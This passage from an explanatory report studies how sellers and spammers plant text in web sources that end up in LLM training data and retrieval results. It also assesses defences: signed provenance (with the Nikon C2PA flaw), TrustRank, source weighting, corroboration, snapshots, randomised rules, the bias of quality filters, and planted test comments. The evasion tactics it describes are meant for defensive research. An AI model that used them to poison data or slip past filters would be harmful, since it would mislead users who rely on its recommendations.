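| Signed provenance | Which device or publisher produced a file | High if the software is sound, almost nothing if it has a flaw | Anyone without supported equipment |

None of the seven signals measures whether a statement is true. A signal that is cheap to fake can still be good enough if a fake earns little, but on Reddit a fake can earn far more than it costs. A comment from an old account costs 20 cents, or 60 cents with 20 upvotes, and NordVPN paid affiliates at least €14 for each new customer. An affiliate would profit if one in 20 such comments brought in a customer, even if Reddit removed the rest.

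Proof of personhood protects votes better than comments, because faking popularity takes hundreds of accounts and planting a recommendation takes only one. Editorial review is a bigger obstacle to manipulation. Wikipedia's reviewers rejected so many company articles that the Orangemoody ring made a business of getting them accepted. But reviewers miss errors that look normal, as the citations of retracted papers showed, and nobody can review billions of web pages by hand.

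### Signed provenance and the Nikon certificates

Signed provenance looks like the hardest signal to fake. The camera or publisher attaches a digital signature to a file, and anyone can check it against a certificate. Nikon follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and added signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025.

Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a way around it. A user could combine several raw images, including one taken without the feature, and the camera would sign the result as authentic. This did not require breaking the encryption. Nikon confirmed the fault the same day and later suspended the service, according to an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon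 revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

Revoking a certificate works only if the sites that verify pictures check that it is still valid. heise online's *Photo news* noted that some sites kept accepting the falsified images. A retrieval system that checks can drop the affected pictures the same day, but a model already trained on them can't.

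The feature was still officially in beta, and Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, made it public. The eight days therefore show how quickly someone could find a weakness, but not how soon a fraudster would have used it.

A filter that kept only signed pictures would also exclude almost every photograph ever taken, and few people can sign new ones. Nikon lists one compatible camera model, requires users to register and doesn't offer its signing service in some countries. A signature can show which camera took a picture, but not whether somebody staged the scene.

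### Trust spread from hand-picked sites

Links are easy to fake because PageRank gives every page a small score of its own, so a farm of worthless pages has something to pass on. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, gave that starting score only to sites that a person had checked:

**t** = α**Tt** + (1 − α)**d**

Here **t** is the list of trust scores, and **T** divides each site's trust equally among the sites it links to. A site passes on a share α of its trust, which they set at 0.85. The list **d** holds the starting scores, which are zero for every site except the hand-picked seeds. If no trusted site links to a link farm, directly or through others, its hundred pages have no trust to pass on.

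The researchers looked for seed sites from which following links would reach as much of the web as possible. They took the 25,000 sites that did best on this measure, but many were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory and so linked to almost everything. They then removed sites that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, company or government body.

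They then scored 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index. To test the method, they divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and into 20 groups of the same sizes by TrustRank, then classified a sample by hand. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none.

That is a good result from 178 seeds, but spammers did not yet have any reason to adapt to TrustRank. The researchers describe two ways they could. One is to post links on an unmoderated message board that trusted sites link to. The other is to build a honey pot, a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam.

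More than a third of the sites had no inbound links, so they got no trust, however good they were. Gyöngyi and colleagues point out that such sites already ranked low. They also had to leave 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of their test, because too many people published there for a single label to fit. Reddit has the same problem today, since trusting the whole site also means trusting the planted comments. A developer would have to assign trust to individual communities or accounts.

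### Dividing weight between two sources

Frankel and Kartik's formula for one source can be extended to two that are meant to measure the same thing, for instance a forum and a review site. If sellers' ability to game one source is unrelated to their ability to game the other, then

Loss = (1 − β₁ − β₂)² + k₁β₁⁴ + k₂β₂⁴

The weights are β₁ and β₂. Each k measures the error that gaming causes in its source at a given weight, and equals manipulability squared times the variance in gaming ability. The first term is again the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, whose variance is set to 1.

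The results below are an illustration calculated from this extension. They don't come from Frankel and Kartik's paper, and they describe no real source.

| Case | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One source, k = 1 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| Two sources, k = 1 for both, gamed independently | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.088 |
| The same, but each seller is equally good at gaming both | 0.39 and 0.39 | 0.141 |
| Two sources, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 8, gamed independently | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.156 |

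Adding a second source cuts the loss by more than two-thirds. Part of the gain comes from independence, because a product whose maker games the forum may have honest ratings on the review site. But a second source helps even when the same sellers game both equally well. Halving a source's weight halves both the gaming there and the share of it that reaches the score, so each source does a quarter of the damage it would do alone.

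This gain depends on sellers having to pay for each source separately. If one press release or one copied comment changes both, the two count as one source and the loss goes back to 0.289.

In the last row, one source is much easier to game than the other. It should still get half the weight of the better one, because the best weights are inversely proportional to the cube root of k. Dropping it would raise the loss from 0.156 to 0.289. Giving both sources a weight of 0.42 would raise the loss to about 0.31, slightly worse than dropping the second source. A developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of which source is easier to game.

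The formula assumes that both sources would be perfectly accurate if nobody gamed them. Real sources also contain honest mistakes, which a developer would have to account for when setting the weights.

### Independent corroboration

A retrieval system can apply the same idea to individual claims by repeating a recommendation only if a second, independent source supports it. But it is difficult to tell whether two sources are independent. A system that counted the news coverage of Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax as independent sources would have rated the hoax as more likely to be true.

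Counting owners instead of web addresses would help with networks such as Pravda. Timing and wording can also reveal a common origin. A search engine could look for recommendations that use nearly the same sentence and appear in several places in the same week, much as StarScout did with GitHub stars.

The Cornell Tech researchers tested blocking and text checks but reported no test of a corroboration rule, so we can only guess how it would affect planted recommendations. A more predictable drawback is that it would penalize useful answers nobody else can confirm, such as one Reddit user's method for canceling an obscure contract. Such answers are a large part of why people search Reddit.

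### Caps, older text and snapshots

A cap limits how much of a training set, or how many citations in an answer, can come from one source. Olmo 3's maximum of seven repeats is a similar limit, but it applies to quality tiers, not websites.

Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a strict cap would reduce a model's performance. They removed one category of text at a time from The Pile, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest, and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The average score fell by 0.3% without Wikipedia and rose by 0.4% without the small category of social text. It fell by 4.8% without Common Crawl and by 2.7% without books. A developer could limit Wikipedia or social sites and lose very little on such tests, but variety in the training text seems to matter a good deal.

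The researchers weren't studying how sources are gamed, and exam-style questions don't test whether a model knows, for example, which vacuum cleaners people regret buying. A per-domain cap would also do little to stop someone who owns 150 domains.

Another option is to favour text that people wrote before anyone had a reason to game it. Reddit comments from before July 2023 can't be a reaction to Google's ranking change. The developer has to date each comment, not just its thread, because spammers add comments to old threads. The date when a crawler first saved the text is also safer to use than the date shown on the page, which the site's owner can change. Older text should contain less covert promotion, though it isn't free of it.

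One drawback of old text is that it goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers from different years. Each year of difference between the training text and the test data lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.4 points on average, even after further training on examples from the same year as the test data. A model with 20 million parameters showed no significant loss, so today's much larger models might lose more than 0.4 points.

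At that rate, using three-year-old text would mean losing a little over one point. That loss is tolerable for chemistry or plumbing, but text that old is useless to someone who wants to know about a phone released last month. A developer could give the older text full weight and include newer text from the same source at a lower weight.

Researchers have proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day, which would give volunteers time to undo more of the vandalism. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier, but they have not tested this.

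Taking copies of Wikipedia at random times would stop attackers from editing just before each one. Wikipedia makes a copy about every 15 days, and a bad edit that lasts an hour and a half would have about a 0.4% chance of being online at a random moment in that interval. A paid edit that survives for a year would be in every copy made that year. Delays and random timing therefore work much better against vandals than against public relations firms.

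### Secret rules, random rules and open science

Keeping a rule secret slows attempts to game it, as the Kenyan experiment showed. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) consider secrecy impractical as a lasting solution because some information always leaks. They study rules that are public but partly random.

To extend one of their examples, suppose a website deserves to be included if its quality score is at least 50, and raising the score by one point costs a third of what inclusion is worth. If the cutoff is 50, sites at 48 and 49 will pay to reach it. A cutoff of 52 keeps them out, but the deserving sites at 50 and 51 have to pay to get in.

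A lottery avoids both problems. The developer could include a third of the sites that score 49, two-thirds of those that score 50, and all of those above. One more point then adds at most a third to a site's chance of inclusion, so it is never worth buying. The lottery does cause a few mistakes, since some sites at 49 get in and some at 50 don't.

The developer has a reason to abandon the random rule, because once nobody is gaming, a fixed cutoff of 50 would make no mistakes. If sites expect that switch, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that a random rule that beats every fixed one is always unstable in this way unless the developer can commit to it. Competition adds to the problem, because one company among many gains little by making its own rule less accurate.

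They suggest blurring the data instead. A ranking system that receives vote counts only in broad, noisy bands can't go back to a precise cutoff, because it doesn't have the precise numbers. In some of their examples, this makes decisions more accurate and fairer to groups that find gaming harder. These results are theoretical, consider only a single score, and use no data from a real platform.

GPT-3's filter already selected pages partly at random, but the odds rose steeply with a page's quality score. Raising the score from 0.9 to 1 increased the page's chance of selection by 58 percentage points. With The Pile's gentler setting, the same improvement added only 25 points, so page owners had less to gain from polishing their pages, but more bad pages got in.

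Secrecy also conflicts with open science. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study the sources and tools that open projects publish, though this seems to help the owner of a whole page more than someone who leaves a comment. But outsiders can find a filter's faults only if they can run it. Most of what we know about how planted text gets past filters, or whose writing they remove, comes from public filters or from copies that researchers built.

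A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule after collecting the data, as OpenAI did with its karma minimum for WebText. Researchers can then examine the method, but it is too late for sellers to exploit it in that dataset. If the developer uses the same rule for the next dataset, sellers will know it in advance, so the rule has to work despite that.

### Whose writing a filter removes

A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia and published books also favours people who write that way. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores.

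Each of these effects was modest. Scores were about one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, all the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation. Subject mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

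Articles that used words like "I" or "you" scored about five points lower, which is a drawback for anyone who values the first-hand experience that Google hoped to find in forums.

The filter didn't make up for this by choosing more accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues also used it to score about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers considered reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Propaganda written like a newspaper article would therefore score higher than a teenager's truthful report about their school.

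A later study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), found similar patterns when it tested ten filters on the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs did slightly worse. When a GPT-3-style filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of those by home inspectors. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, though an earlier check had identified all of them as probably English. But a country's scores were not significantly linked to its national income, and pages by individuals did better than those by organisations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

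Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the English associated with white Americans. An automatic classifier had picked out the texts, which makes this finding less certain. When native speakers checked texts from another dataset that the classifier had given similarly high scores, they recognised the dialect in less than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to remove. Two of the three filters that didn't disfavour the dialect used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a preference for text that resembles Wikipedia can't fully explain the disparity.

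Because subject has such a large effect, one remedy is to compare pages only with others on the same topic, as Olmo 3 does. A home inspector's page then competes with other pages about houses rather than with news reports. This doesn't help pages written in dialect or in the first person.

A milder filter would also exclude fewer people by mistake. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 9% of a web dataset, their model's average score on questions rose by 2.5%. Removing 54% raised it by only 0.7%. But FineWeb-Edu's very strict filter produced large gains, so the best level of strictness depends on the filter and on what the model is for.

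### Planting harmless test text

A developer can test a filter by planting comments in saved copies of web pages, as Graf and colleagues did to measure inclusion probability. The planted text never appears on the public web, and no model in use is trained on it.

A lab could get better answers than outsiders because it would test its own crawler and unpublished filters. The method still leaves out the websites' own moderators and spam filters.

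The test can be small. At Dolma 3's survival rate of about 4%, about 40 of 1,000 test comments would remain, give or take 12, which is enough to notice if a new filter halved or doubled the number.

The same test could compare untried remedies. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before filtering, judging them separately from the rest of the page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing all comments would certainly stop planted ones, but it would also remove most of the text on forums.

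The test set for a quality filter should include honest text as well as advertising. A developer could plant first-hand accounts of repairs, paragraphs in dialect and pages by people with unglamorous jobs alongside the advertisements, then count how many of each get through. A filter that removes half the planted advertisements and two-thirds of the honest text has made the dataset worse, but a count of removed spam would not show it.
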